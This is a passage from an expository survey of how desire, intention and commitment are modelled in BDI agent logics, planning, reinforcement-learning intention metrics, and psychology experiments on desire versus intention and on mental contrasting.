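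Putting beliefs first is not enough, though. Suppose Thomason would like a decaf coffee, can have one only if the café has decaf, and doesn't know whether it does. No belief rule applies at first, so the desire rule adds "I have decaf". The belief rule then adds "decaf is available". Wanting the coffee has led Thomason to conclude that the café has decaf, even though the desire overrode no belief.

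BDP blocks this with its check on plans. Ordering a decaf produces one only if the café has it, and nothing in the belief rules supports that, so no plan passes. The same check stops someone who left their umbrella at home from planning to have it in an hour by waiting. Pandžić and colleagues instead reverse the direction of the rule. In their system, the agent needs decaf to be available in order to have the coffee, so the agent has to check that it is available and cannot infer this from the desire.

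In the possibilistic framework, only information changes the degrees of possibility, so wanting decaf can't make the agent believe there is any. She could still adopt it as a goal and go and ask, because having decaf is possible as far as she knows. Similarly, desires don't change a budgeted planner's description of the current state. The planner starts from that description, and its values affect only which reachable outcome it prefers.

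Thomason acknowledges a gap in BDP's check. For example, it is true that a robot can move block A to the table only if block B was not on top of it, but B's absence is a precondition of the move, not an effect. If the robot wants B not to be on A now and has no information about where B is, BDP will accept moving A as a plan for achieving this, because B's absence follows from the move. Thomason suspects that the solution is to represent causes explicitly, since the rule about moving A is not causal.

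Wishful thinking can also affect the choice between extensions. When an agent's beliefs conflict, some extensions may differ in what they assume about the world. Thomason warns against choosing among these by utility, because the most attractive plan may rest on a false assumption. It is safer to choose the most plausible beliefs first and then compare the plans that fit them.

Boella and colleagues think there is an exception when the evidence is evenly balanced. Their example is a politician who believes that liberal policies and government spending each reduce unemployment, and that lower unemployment leads to re-election. A trustworthy adviser then convinces him that liberal policies will not get him re-elected. He must give up either his belief that liberal policies reduce unemployment or his belief that lower unemployment leads to re-election.

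Keeping his faith in liberal policies because he would like it to be justified would be wishful thinking. But he has a better reason to keep his belief about elections. If that belief is false, he will lose whether or not he holds it, but if it is true, holding it will lead him to increase spending and win. Without it, he would do nothing and miss his chance.

This argument works only if his beliefs have no effect on whether they are true, as Boella and colleagues note. It also assumes that trying is free, but government spending costs money. A politician who could hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence would not need the argument, because he could assign a 50% chance to lower unemployment winning elections and decide whether the spending was worth the risk. The exception is therefore most useful for agents that must commit to one set of beliefs to save time.

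None of these methods protects an agent against wishful thinking in its inputs. If Noor had only five hours and persuaded herself that the garden would take three, she would choose the lecture and the garden and run out of time.

### What the methods cost

The methods differ in how much work they require, both from the program and from whoever supplies its rules and numbers.

| Method | What someone must supply | Main cost of computing |
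|---|---|---|
| BDP | Belief and desire rules, and utilities for the final choice | Checking consistency, possibly for many extensions |
| BOID | Rules, and a ranking of them | Small for one extension, but larger if the ranking is incomplete |
| Possibilistic framework | Rules, and degrees of possibility and desire | Covering every possible state, unless the program works on formulas |
| Planning under a budget | Values, costs and a budget | Searching through combinations of goals and plans |

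BDP is the furthest from a working program. It uses first-order logic, in which no procedure can check consistency in every case. Thomason says its most obvious weakness is the lack of good ideas for implementing it. The number of extensions can also grow quickly. An agent with ten separate pairs of conflicting desires could have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions to compare.

With a complete ranking, BOID avoids this problem because the agent applies one rule at a time and never has to reconsider. Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype in Prolog and kept its consistency checks simple by storing each extension as a list of basic facts and their negations.

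The possibilistic framework assigns a number to every state of the world, and twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million states. *Syntactic Possibilistic Goal Generation* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2014) later presented algorithms that give the same results by working on formulas instead of states, which makes an efficient program possible.

Over-subscription planning is hard even in restricted forms. Del Toro and colleagues prove that deciding whether a cut-down plan can reach a given value within a budget is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. They still solve it exactly, with either a planner or integer programming, a standard technique for optimising whole-number choices. *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel, 2004) reports that two approximate planners, which used rules of thumb, found net-benefit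 plans of similar quality to those of an integer-programming planner with a small fraction of the computation.

Getting people to supply utility values may be harder than computing with them. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* uses no utility function, on the assumption that users' preferences among soft goals are hard to elicit and don't fit such a function.

Noor could have chosen by ranking her desires instead of giving them numbers. With six hours, the garden fits with either the lecture or the run, so she only needs to know that she prefers the lecture to the run. With five hours, she prefers the run and the garden together to the garden alone, and the garden alone to the lecture. She needs numbers only when one thing she wants very much competes with several that she wants less. If a friend invited her on a six-hour hike worth 8, the hike would come first in her ranking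 and take up the whole day, although the lecture and the garden together are worth 13.

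## Commitment: what an intention adds to a selected desire

Noor has six hours free on Saturday, and her best choice is to plant her garden in the morning and hear the lecture at three. On Friday evening she decides to go to the lecture and books a seat. Her desire to hear it is no stronger than it was an hour earlier, and she still wants to run, but she now treats her plan for three o'clock as settled.

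### What intentions do

In Michael Bratman's planning theory, an intention differs from a desire mainly in how it affects the agent's later thinking. On the definition that Sinhababu quotes from him, Noor intends to hear the lecture if she has three dispositions:

- to go when the time comes, which Bratman calls controlling her conduct
- not to deliberate any further about whether to go, unless she learns something new and relevant
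- to work out how to go, for example by choosing a bus.

Bratman's example is a trip to a library at noon. Even if he wants to go there most, he might still be seriously considering a concert instead when noon arrives. If he *intends* to go to the library, he has stopped weighing up the concert, and he leaves at noon.

An intention also screens out options that conflict with it. If a friend invites Noor to tea at half past three, she can say that she is busy without comparing tea with the lecture. Her desire to run also conflicts with the lecture, but it never stopped her from considering the lecture. Screening saves a lot of thought, but it should not be absolute. The agent that Bratman, Israel and Pollack designed in 1988 could override the screen for an option that seemed important enough. Noor would need a similar override if she heard that her grandmother was ill.

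### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque describe commitment by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. In their logic, an agent has a *persistent goal* that p if:

1. She has the goal that p will be true at some later time.
2. She believes that p is not true now.
3. She will not drop the goal until she believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

An agent intends an action if she has a persistent goal to do it and to believe, just before doing it, that she is about to. The belief condition excludes lucky accidents. If Noor walked into the wrong room and found herself listening to the lecture she had planned to hear, she would not have carried out her intention.

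Cohen and Levesque call this kind of commitment fanatical, because Noor would have to keep the goal even if she lost all interest in the subject. They also define a *relativised* commitment, which the agent can drop when she believes some further condition holds. For example, Noor might be committed to attending the lecture unless a different speaker takes over. This is closer to how people make plans, but the strength of the commitment then depends on the condition. If the condition were that she no longer felt like going, she could drop the goal as soon as she lost the desire.

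Because Noor's persistent goal is to hear the lecture at "some later time", it survives if the organisers move the lecture to the following Saturday, whereas a goal of hearing it *this* Saturday would not.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff do not define intention in terms of goals and beliefs. They treat it as a basic state and add a separate axiom for how long the agent keeps it. Let p be "Noor hears the lecture", and let I be her intention that p will eventually come true on every path:

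I = INTEND(inevitable ◇p), where ◇ means "eventually".

Each of their three commitment strategies then has the form

I → inevitable(I U X).

This means that if Noor has the intention, she keeps it *until* (U) X becomes true, or forever if X never does. The strategies differ only in what X is.

| Strategy | X | If the organisers cancel | If she loses interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(p) | Keeps the intention | Keeps it |
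| Single-minded | BEL(p) or not BEL(optional ◇p) | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | BEL(p) or not GOAL(optional ◇p) | Drops it | Drops it |

Losing interest here means that hearing the lecture is no longer one of Noor's goals. The open-minded strategy mentions only goals, but it still leads her to drop the intention after a cancellation, because strong realism rules out goals that she believes she can't achieve.

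Blind commitment has a very odd consequence:

1. Noor keeps her intention until she believes that she has heard the lecture.
2. Rao and Georgeff assume that every intention ends at some point, in order to rule out endless procrastination.
3. At some point, therefore, she will believe that she has heard the lecture.

This follows even if the organisers cancel. She also cannot accept the news of the cancellation in the meantime, because in this logic an agent who intends something must believe that it is an option. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

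A single-minded Noor would sit through a lecture that no longer interested her. This strategy seems foolish for a free afternoon, but it can be sensible when changing plans takes a lot of effort. In Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, one agent works out the order in which aircraft will land and keeps to it until it believes all the aircraft have landed, or no longer believes the next one can arrive on time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still meet its landing time, the agent does not recalculate, even though a better order may now exist.

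Rao and Georgeff apply commitment only to intentions because an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires. Noor can't decide to keep finding the subject interesting or to keep believing that the lecture will take place, but she can decide to keep her intention. This is a good reason, but it counts against their own blind strategy, because an agent that rejects unwelcome news needs the control over its beliefs that they say it lacks.

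They also suggest mixing the strategies. An agent could be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means, so that Noor would give up the lecture if she lost interest but would not reconsider which bus to take. Sometimes the opposite mixture is better. In an example from Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, a thirsty agent goes to a shop to buy a can of soda, but the shop has sold out and has only bottled water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language, might give up on quenching its thirst altogether. One written in their earlier language, CANPLAN, might wait indefinitely for more soda. Their revised language lets the agent give up on the soda but keep the goal of quenching its thirst. The agent abandons its current approach only if it has another it can act on, because otherwise it may do better to wait.

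### How often to reconsider

All three strategies specify when an agent can drop an intention, but the agent still has to notice when those conditions are met. Rao and Georgeff describe two extreme policies. Classical decision theory requires the agent to choose again whenever its situation changes, which can use up the time in which it should be acting. A standard computer program runs to the end without checking whether its task is still worth doing, so an agent that works this way can keep pursuing something pointless.

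In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared policies between these extremes in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear. The agent scored points by reaching holes before they disappeared. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. A *bold* agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step.

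Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and each step and each deliberation takes one unit of time. A bold agent deliberates once and arrives after 11 units. A cautious agent deliberates before every step and arrives after 20, and the hole may be gone by then. But if the hole vanishes after the third step, the bold agent wastes its next seven steps.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast. Bold agents also improved when they reconsidered as soon as their target hole disappeared. That rule resembles single-minded commitment, because the agent persists until its goal becomes impossible.

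These were small simulations with very simple agents, so we can infer little from their results about people or current AI systems, but the trade-off is general. Reconsidering is useful only if it would change the agent's mind, and the agent often can't know whether it would without reconsidering. Rao and Georgeff propose reconsidering only after significant changes, but they assume that the agent can detect such changes instantly. Noor can tell at a glance that an email about the lecture matters, but it is much harder for her to tell whether a slightly worse weather forecast should make her reconsider her plans for the garden.

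### Plans that depend on other plans

Most work on commitment is about how long an agent should keep an intention, but the agent must also decide *when* to act on it. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three versions of a household robot called Bobby. The first drops its current task each time someone gives it a new order. The second puts off the shopping until the last moment, is delayed by an open bridge, and arrives after the shop has closed. The third is supposed to shop at two and cook at six, but at noon it accepts an order to clean the house, which takes three hours, and dinner is not made.

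In their logic, an intention is a pair (a, t), an action and the time at which the agent will do it. Such an intention affects the agent's beliefs in two ways:

- The agent believes that the action's results will follow, but only on the supposition that it carries out its intentions. van Zee and colleagues call this a *weak* belief.
- The agent cannot believe that the action's preconditions will be false. It need not believe that they will be true, so it can treat them as assumptions.

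Noor can therefore plan to buy seedlings at nine without knowing whether the garden centre has any. She then weakly believes that she will have seedlings by ten, and she can make further plans based on this belief, such as planting them and watering them in the evening. If she learns that the centre has sold out, she has to drop the intention to buy seedlings, the belief that she will have them, and every plan that depended on that belief.

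The agent's beliefs and intentions are *coherent* if it weakly believes that it could carry out all its intentions together. This condition can be too easy to satisfy. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and later to buy cleaning equipment, but has money for only one. The two intentions are still coherent if Bobby could rob a bank in between. If robbing the bank is the only way to carry out both, the logic may imply that Bobby will do it, even though it would like to avoid that. The agent therefore needs to check both whether its plans are possible and what they would commit it to.

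Even a coherent set of intentions may leave the timing of action open. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) points out that a lasting intention can lie dormant or be deferred, and that having it does not determine when to act on it. His example is an AI assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a health alert because the user has not moved for hours, and a burst of messages about a school event. The assistant has a standing commitment to help with all three, but it must still judge which one justifies an interruption now. The paper offers a framework for such judgements but no experiments.

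### Three senses of partial commitment

Calling Noor "already partly committed" to the lecture when she only wanted to hear it could mean that her desire deserved consideration when she decided what to do, that commitment comes in degrees, or that she was keeping several plans open.

Noor's desire to run gives the run a claim on her attention when she decides how to spend the afternoon. Other considerations can defeat this claim, much as an exception can block a default, but it remains even when defeated. If the organisers cancel the lecture, she will probably think of the run at once. "Commitment" is a misleading word for this claim, because it comes with the desire, before she has settled anything. She can ignore the run without going back on anything, whereas deciding to skip the lecture would mean changing her mind.

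It is less clear whether commitment comes in degrees. Desire clearly does, although *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* observes that people also speak of simply wanting something. Intention seems different. In *Degrees of Intention*, McGinn considers the sentence "I somewhat intend to go to the gym today" and asks what a lukewarm intention would feel like. He suggests that deciding seems to be all or nothing, though he is also drawn to the opposite view.

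Both views can be right if we separate having an intention from how firmly one holds it. Noor has either settled on the lecture or not, but once she has, it may take more or less to make her reconsider. In Sinhababu's example, a woman changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on the way to the bar, but firmly intends to accept an excellent job. Kinny and Georgeff measured something similar when they counted the steps an agent took before reconsidering, and psychologists ask people to rate how committed they are to a goal. Intention has degrees in this sense, and they differ from strength of desire, since Noor could be immovable about a dental appointment she hardly wants.

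The philosopher Richard Holton proposed the idea of a *partial intention* for cases in which someone keeps several plans open. For example, a man with overdue library books plans to return them and also plans to renew them online, in case one of these doesn't work out. He can't fully intend both, because he knows he won't carry out both. Holton suggests that he partially intends each. An intention is partial if the agent has at least one alternative intention meant to achieve the same end.

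Holton pairs this with an account of belief. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that someone who intends to do something need not fully believe that she will do it if she tries. She may only regard both success and failure as live possibilities. The man with the books can have this attitude to both plans.

A partial intention does much more than a desire, because it gives a person reason to prepare. The man should pack both his books and his laptop, since leaving either behind would undermine his plans. Noor, who merely wanted to run, had no reason to pack her running shoes until she decided to go. But a partial intention doesn't screen out the competing plan, as a full intention would, so it lies between desire and intention, though closer to intention.

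However, ordinary intentions may be enough to describe the case. We could say that the man fully intends to deal with his books one way or the other, and fully intends to pack whatever either method would require, but hasn't yet chosen a method. This description is simpler and explains the packing equally well. It works less well if he has already started on both plans, say by setting off for the library while the renewal page loads on his phone, because he then seems to be pursuing each one and not just preparing to choose.

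A version of the preface paradox gives another reason to doubt that a rational person's intentions must always fit together. A historian may believe every claim in her book and yet reasonably admit in the preface that at least one is probably false. Goldstein (2016), in *A preface paradox for intention*, argues that intention has a similar paradox. Someone might make thirty realistic plans for the coming year and still expect to fail at one. It would be unreasonable to make her give up a plan when she has no idea which one will fail. This supports some tolerance for full intentions that don't fit together, but it doesn't establish that any of the thirty is partial, since she may have no alternative to any of them.

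### Whether intention is a basic state

Bratman treats intention as a state in its own right, whereas Sinhababu argues that human intentions are just desires in the right position. On his account, an agent intends that p if, for some behaviour B and situation S:

1. She desires p.
2. She believes that S will come about, and that doing B in S would make p more likely.
3. If she believed that S had come about, the desire and the belief would cause her to begin B without further practical reasoning.

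Noor intends to hear the lecture if she wants to hear it, believes that catching the two o'clock bus will help, and would set off at two without having to think about it again. For the second condition, she need only believe that catching the bus would make hearing the lecture more likely. A basketball player who shoots from beyond halfway in the last second can therefore intend to score, even though he knows he will probably miss.

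Bratman's best argument is the library case, in which the agent has a strongest desire but has not settled what to do. Sinhababu replies that this argument works only against identifying intention with a strong desire alone. His third condition excludes someone who is still considering the concert, because that person would need to think further before leaving. This answers the objection, but it makes his account rely heavily on the third condition. Bratman could say that an agent whose state leads to action without further reasoning has already settled the matter, and the dispute would then be about what keeps it settled.

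Michael Ridge, who also favours a reduction, had suggested adding a desire not to deliberate any more. Sinhababu rejects this because desires direct attention to their objects. Someone who wanted not to deliberate would keep checking whether she was deliberating, which isn't how people usually stop. He thinks not reconsidering an intention needs no special explanation, since people rarely reconsider their beliefs without a reason either.

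He explains why one intention excludes another by appealing to beliefs about the future. If Mike believes at eight in the morning that he will go to the library at noon, he won't plan to be elsewhere then, just as he won't plan to issue a papal bull if he believes he won't be Pope. An intention normally produces such a belief. On this view, inconsistent intentions are rare for the same reason as inconsistent beliefs, though both are possible. For example, a man may plan to be at a film from six to eight and at a restaurant at seven.

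Prediction is a weaker substitute for intention than this suggests. Suppose Noor expects to oversleep on Saturday. She might avoid making plans for eight o'clock, as Sinhababu would predict, but she might also set three alarms. If she intended to sleep late, setting alarms would make no sense. Someone who believes she will do something can still consider whether to prevent it, a question she would normally have settled if she intended to do it. Sinhababu can reply that Noor has no desire to oversleep, so the desire in an intention explains why people don't work against it. But then the belief alone does not explain exclusion.

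Sinhababu's best argument comes from cases where commitment fails. In one, Susie has decided to leave Robert, who steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead and how charming he will be. When he does what she expected, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Sinhababu attributes this to vivid experience, which strengthens a desire's power to motivate. He takes a desire's motivational force to be its strength multiplied by how much the action would raise the chance of satisfying it.

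The same thing could happen to Noor. If going to the hall raises her chance of hearing the lecture from 0 to 0.9, and her desire to hear it has a strength of 6, that desire has a force of 5.4. Her desire to run has a strength of 5, and also a force of 5 because the run is certain to go ahead. On the way to the hall she passes her club warming up in the sun, and the strength of her desire to run rises to 6. She hasn't learned anything relevant, but on Sinhababu's account this desire now has more force, 6 against 5.4, and she may well join the run. Bratman's theory is also compatible with her changing her mind, since it describes a disposition not to reconsider, and dispositions can fail. But it doesn't by itself explain why this disposition fails for Susie and not for someone with a steadier desire.

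If intention has a stability of its own, people should often keep to a decision even after an alternative becomes slightly more attractive than the option they chose. If intention is only a well-placed desire, they should switch, unless inattention or the effort of switching stops them. Everyday examples can't settle which account is right, because a further desire, such as a desire to be reliable, can usually explain why someone persisted.

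Sinhababu limits his claim to human psychology. He accepts that engineers could follow Bratman and build AI systems whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires. A program with a separate store of intentions therefore shows that such a state would be useful to an agent with limited time, but it is not evidence against his claim about people.

### Measuring desire and intention in trained agents

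Unlike a BDI program, a program trained by reinforcement learning usually has no readable list of intentions, so researchers have tried to infer its desires and intentions from its behavior.

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) studied agents trained to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks work together. A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup, collects it in a dish and delivers it. The researchers recorded 1,500 games and described each moment by a few facts, such as what the cook was holding and whether the pot was ready. From the recordings they estimated P(s), how often the agent is in state s, and P(s′, a | s), how often from there it takes action a and ends up in state s′. These probabilities form a *policy graph*, whose points are states and whose arrows are actions.

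A desire in this method is a guess by a human observer. It consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would satisfy the desire in those states. For the desire to serve soup, S_d contains the states in which the cook is holding soup and facing the serving counter, and a_d is pressing the button that hands it over. The first check is how often the agent takes the opportunity when it has one:

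P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(a_d | s) P(s) / Σ P(s), summing over the states in S_d.

Most of the time the cook is nowhere near the counter, so the method also looks ahead. The strength of an intention in state s is the probability that the agent will go on to satisfy the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path),

summing over every path from s to a state in S_d that does not satisfy the desire on the way. Suppose that a cook holding soup has a 0.8 chance of reaching the counter, and then a 0.9 chance of delivering the soup. If it never gets a second opportunity, I_d is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

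The observer attributes an intention only if I_d reaches a *commitment threshold* C. Two further numbers then measure how well the method explains the agent:

- *Interpretability* is the proportion of time for which the observer can attribute an intention: Σ P(s), over states where I_d(s) ≥ C.
- *Reliability* is how often the agent fulfils an attributed intention: Σ I_d(s) P(s) / Σ P(s), over the same states.

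Raising C makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. With C at 0.5, the best result came from an agent in a kitchen where each cook could reach only some of the equipment. The observer could attribute an intention to it 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled that intention 91% of the time. In a simpler kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving soup also fulfilled their intentions very reliably, but the observer could attribute one only about 15% of the time. These agents appeared idle for most of the game.

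The method also revealed a failure that the scores didn't show. In one kitchen, a trained agent was never in a position to satisfy any of the proposed desires, but it and its partner still scored reasonably well together because the partner did all the work.

These results show that the method can predict and check behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it measures intention. An agent that moved at random also had high reliability in the few states where the observer attributed an intention to it, because in those states almost anything it did would eventually satisfy a desire. The "commitment" threshold is how confident the observer must be before attributing an intention, not how strongly the agent resists reconsidering.

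The method can't detect desires that the agent can't satisfy. In one game, a cook went about 80 steps with no intention that the observer could identify, and a closer look showed that its partner had failed to pass it a plate. The observer could not tell from the numbers whether the cook still wanted to serve soup. The method would never detect Noor's desire to talk with her grandfather. It therefore works much better for goals that an agent is successfully pursuing than for desires.

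Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, offers a measure that deals better with the random agent. His aim is to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. For a given outcome, let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any way of acting could give it, and let P_π be the probability under the agent's actual policy. Then

agency = P_max − P_min,

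intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Suppose a car has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian if it drives as safely as possible and a 90% chance if it drives as dangerously as possible. Its agency is the difference, 0.8. If its actual policy gives a 15% chance, the quotient is 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06, so a collision looks like an accident. If its policy gives an 85% chance, the quotient is about 0.94. But if the possible range is only from 80% to 85%, agency is 0.05 and the quotient is very little evidence of intention, because the car could hardly have changed the outcome. If any behaviour in a given state would satisfy an agent's desire, the agent has no agency over that outcome, so it isn't credited with intending it.

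When the original situation gives too little evidence, the method generates counterfactual scenarios and analyses the agent's behaviour in those too. Cano Córdoba's case study used the method to distinguish intentional from accidental traffic collisions in a model. The method needs a model of the environment good enough to calculate the best and worst possible behaviour, which is much easier for a simulated street than a real one.

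A side effect can still have a high quotient. If a patient could have stayed at home but goes to have a tooth filled, and fillings always hurt, her quotient for being in pain is 1, although she doesn't intend the pain. A counterfactual scenario could distinguish the side effect from what she intends. If the dentist offered her an anaesthetic and she took it, her quotient for pain would fall towards 0, while her quotient for the filling would stay at 1.

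## Experiments on desire, fantasy and commitment in people

Researchers can ask people what they want and what they have decided to do, whereas they can only watch a trained agent. Psychologists have used such questions to study how people tell a desire from an intention, and how imagining a desirable future can lead someone to commit to bringing it about.

### How people tell desires from intentions

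Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, study how ordinary people classify a state of mind as a desire or an intention. They introduce the question with the case of Brian, who keeps talking to his friends about marriage and writing about it in his diary. Lisa wonders whether he only wishes to propose to her or has decided to. Malle and Knobe set aside what desires and intentions really are, so their findings are about people's concepts of the two and would hold even if Sinhababu were right that an intention is just a desire in the right position.

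They propose that people use three criteria:

- **Content:** a desire can be about anything, but an intention is about something the person herself will do.
- **Role in reasoning:** a desire is typically where reasoning starts, and an intention is where it ends.
- **Commitment:** someone with an intention has settled on the action.

To test the first criterion, Malle and Knobe took 396 sentences from a database of news text, each with a verb of intention (*intend*, *plan* or *decide*) or desire (*want*, *wish* or *hope*). The words after the verb referred to the agent in 98% of sentences with intention verbs and 63% of those with desire verbs.

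On these figures, an attitude's content is a better sign of desire than of intention. In a text with 100 verbs of each type, we would expect 98 intention verbs and 63 desire verbs to refer to the agent. An attitude to anything else would almost certainly be a desire (37 of 39 cases), but an attitude to the agent's own conduct would be an intention only about 61% of the time (98 of 161). If Lisa learns that Brian likes the idea of proposing, she needs to know more to tell whether he intends to.

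Two coders also rated how much control the agent had over each outcome, from −2 to +2, without seeing the original verb. Average ratings ranged from −0.28 for *wish* to 0.24 for *want* among desire verbs, and from 0.94 for *plan* to 1.46 for *decide* among intention verbs. The gap was smaller when Malle and Knobe compared only cases about the agent's own actions (0.62 for desire verbs and 1.24 for intention verbs).

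Malle and Knobe then gave 109 students sentences with a missing verb. When a speaker said "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight!", 94% of the students chose a verb of desire. Without the word "you", the sentence was about the speaker's own return, and 82% chose a verb of intention. Grammar explains part of this result, because "I decide you to be back" is ungrammatical. Malle and Knobe think the grammar reflects the distinction between desire and intention, which is plausible, but a student could follow the grammar without thinking about the speaker's state of mind.

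Some ordinary uses of "intention" break the rule about content. A woman may buy a lottery ticket "with the intention of winning", although she can't control the draw. Malle and Knobe say that the phrase refers to a desire. More exactly, winning is her goal, and she intends only to buy the ticket.

For the second criterion, 206 students completed short stories. In one, Carl's aim was to show his relatives that he was generous, "so he ___ to make a large charity donation". A verb of intention was chosen by 97%, compared with 43% when Carl was still at an early stage of thinking about the donation and didn't know much about charities. News text gave similar results, but from far fewer cases. There, 42 intention verbs came with an explicit sign of their role in reasoning, and 38 of these were conclusions. Of the 15 desire verbs with such a sign, nine were starting points.

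A state's role in reasoning is only a clue to whether it is a desire or an intention, as Malle and Knobe accept. Noor's desire for seedlings came from reasoning about how to plant her garden, and her intention to hear the lecture led her to reason about buses.

People can't observe the third feature, commitment, directly. Malle and Knobe suggest that people infer it when someone invests in a plan early, turns down alternatives, or announces the plan and so risks looking unreliable if they drop it. In one set of sentences, students chose a verb to describe a woman's attitude to moving to Europe.

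| What the sentence said about the move | Students who chose a verb of intention |
|---|---|
| She has already given notice | 84% |
| It would be next year | 41% |
| It would be "some day", and is a childhood dream | 15% |

Malle and Knobe take this as initial evidence that people treat commitment as a matter of degree. But the percentages are shares of students, so the 41% might think she has definitely decided while everyone else thinks she definitely hasn't. The result is compatible with the view that settling on something is all or nothing and only the evidence for it varies. The sentences also differ in how soon the move would happen, which alone could affect the choice of verb.

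Malle and Knobe expect people to see an error if someone intends to attend a talk and go running at the same hour, but not if she only wants to do both. They also expect people to argue with someone's intentions more readily than with her desires, because she can always reply that she still feels the urge. Both predictions are plausible, but Malle and Knobe leave them as hypotheses for later studies to test.

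All this evidence comes from English, and the experiments used only college students. Some answers came from a 40-minute questionnaire, and Malle and Knobe admit that it did not hold everyone's attention, so the few students who chose an unexpected verb are weak evidence.

### Feasibility, control and time

Perugini and Bagozzi (2004), in *The distinction between desires and intentions*, argue that researchers on attitudes have often treated "desire" and "intention" as synonyms. They propose three differences between the two, and their first study, with 188 participants, supported all three. Desires seemed less performable than intentions, were less closely connected to action, and covered longer periods.

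The second study, with 249 participants, found that actions people both desired and intended seemed more feasible than actions they only desired. This was true for periods of one week and four weeks, but not for four months.

It makes sense to be less strict about feasibility when an action is far in the future. If Noor plans a holiday four months ahead, she has time to find the money and arrange the leave, but a plan for this Saturday must work with what she has now. But the finding doesn't show that people form intentions *because* the actions seem feasible. They may also see an action as more feasible once they have decided on it.

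Bagozzi has also changed his view of how a sense of control affects intention. In an earlier study, Perugini and Bagozzi looked at how much effort 122 students at the University of Rome put into studying, and found that desire *fully mediated* the effect of perceived control on intention. Roughly, students who felt more in control had stronger intentions to study only because they also had a stronger desire to study.

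*Reconceptualizing the desire‐intention relationship in the Model of Goal Directed Behavior* (Atakan and Bagozzi, 2024) treats control as affecting whether a desire leads to an intention. It separates two beliefs that the earlier model had combined: *self-efficacy*, a person's confidence in their own ability, and *perceived control*, their belief that the outcome is up to them. In a two-wave online survey of 403 people about healthy eating, both beliefs affected how closely intention followed desire. Perceived control affected this link when self-efficacy was low but made little difference when it was high.

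Suppose two people have an equally strong desire to eat better, but one doubts that she can. On the earlier model, her doubts should weaken her intention only if they first weaken her desire. On the revised model, they can weaken her intention even if her desire stays just as strong. The revised model fits better with the idea that feasibility limits which desires a person pursues rather than which desires she has. It also resembles Paglieri and Castelfranchi's distinction between lacking the skill to act and lacking the right conditions. The survey is limited evidence for either idea, because it covered only one kind of behaviour and did not manipulate anyone's beliefs about control.

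### Expectations and free fantasies

The second line of research starts with people imagining things they want. *Future thought and behaviour change* (Oettingen, 2012) distinguishes expectations from free fantasies. An *expectation* is a judgement of how likely something is, usually based on how things have gone before. A *free fantasy* is a thought or image of a future event that comes to mind regardless of how likely it is. A student who has almost no chance of getting an A can still enjoy imagining it. Oettingen takes the distinction from the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that imagining a thing is different from believing it exists.

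Fantasies, like desires, don't have to be feasible. Some break the laws of nature, as Noor's would if she imagined her dead grandfather walking into the garden. Most are about things that could happen, and Oettingen thinks these have the most influence on what people do. A fantasy is an episode of imagining, so unlike a desire, it can't persist when the person isn't thinking about it.

*Fantasy realisation theory* is Oettingen's account of how such fantasies lead to action. *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting* (Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter, 2001) describes three modes of thought.

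| Mode | What the person thinks about | Predicted commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Mental contrasting | The desired future, then the present reality that stands in its way | Strong if she expects to succeed, weak if she doesn't |
| Indulging | Only the desired future | Moderate, whatever she expects |
| Dwelling | Only the present reality | Moderate, whatever she expects |

Contrasting is supposed to work as follows:

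1. Noor imagines her garden full of beans.
2. She then thinks about the bindweed that covers the bed.
3. Because she has just imagined the beans, she sees the bindweed as standing in their way and feels that she has to do something about it.
4. This raises the question of whether she *can* clear the bed, and her expectations provide the answer.
5. If she expects to succeed, she becomes strongly committed to planting. If she doesn't, her commitment is weak.

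If she indulges, she enjoys imagining the beans, and nothing prompts her to consider whether she could grow them. If she dwells, she broods about the bindweed without any idea of what she would rather have. In both cases she has an expectation but doesn't use it, so she may try too hard when her chances are poor and not hard enough when they are good.

Oettingen and colleagues use "commitment" to mean how determined a person is to reach a goal, and state in a footnote that they do not mean whether the person has made a decision. Their experiments therefore measure how firmly people hold a goal, but not when an undecided person settles on one.

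### The four experiments

Oettingen and colleagues tested the theory in Berlin. In each experiment, participants rated how likely they were to get the future they wanted and how important it was to them. They then listed four good things about that future and four obstacles to it, in a few words each. After that, the researchers randomly assigned them to different exercises.

The contrasting group wrote freely about two of the good things and two of the obstacles, alternating between the two kinds and starting with a good thing. The indulging group wrote about all four good things, and the dwelling group about all four obstacles. Everyone had already listed both kinds, so the groups differed in which ones they had thought about in detail.

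In the first experiment, 136 women named their most important problem with another person, such as wanting to know someone better. Each woman then chose four of eight sentence openings to complete. Four of the eight required her to make a plan, and the researchers measured planning by how many of these she chose. She also rated how much a happy ending depended on outside circumstances, and the researchers treated a low rating as a sign that she took responsibility for it.

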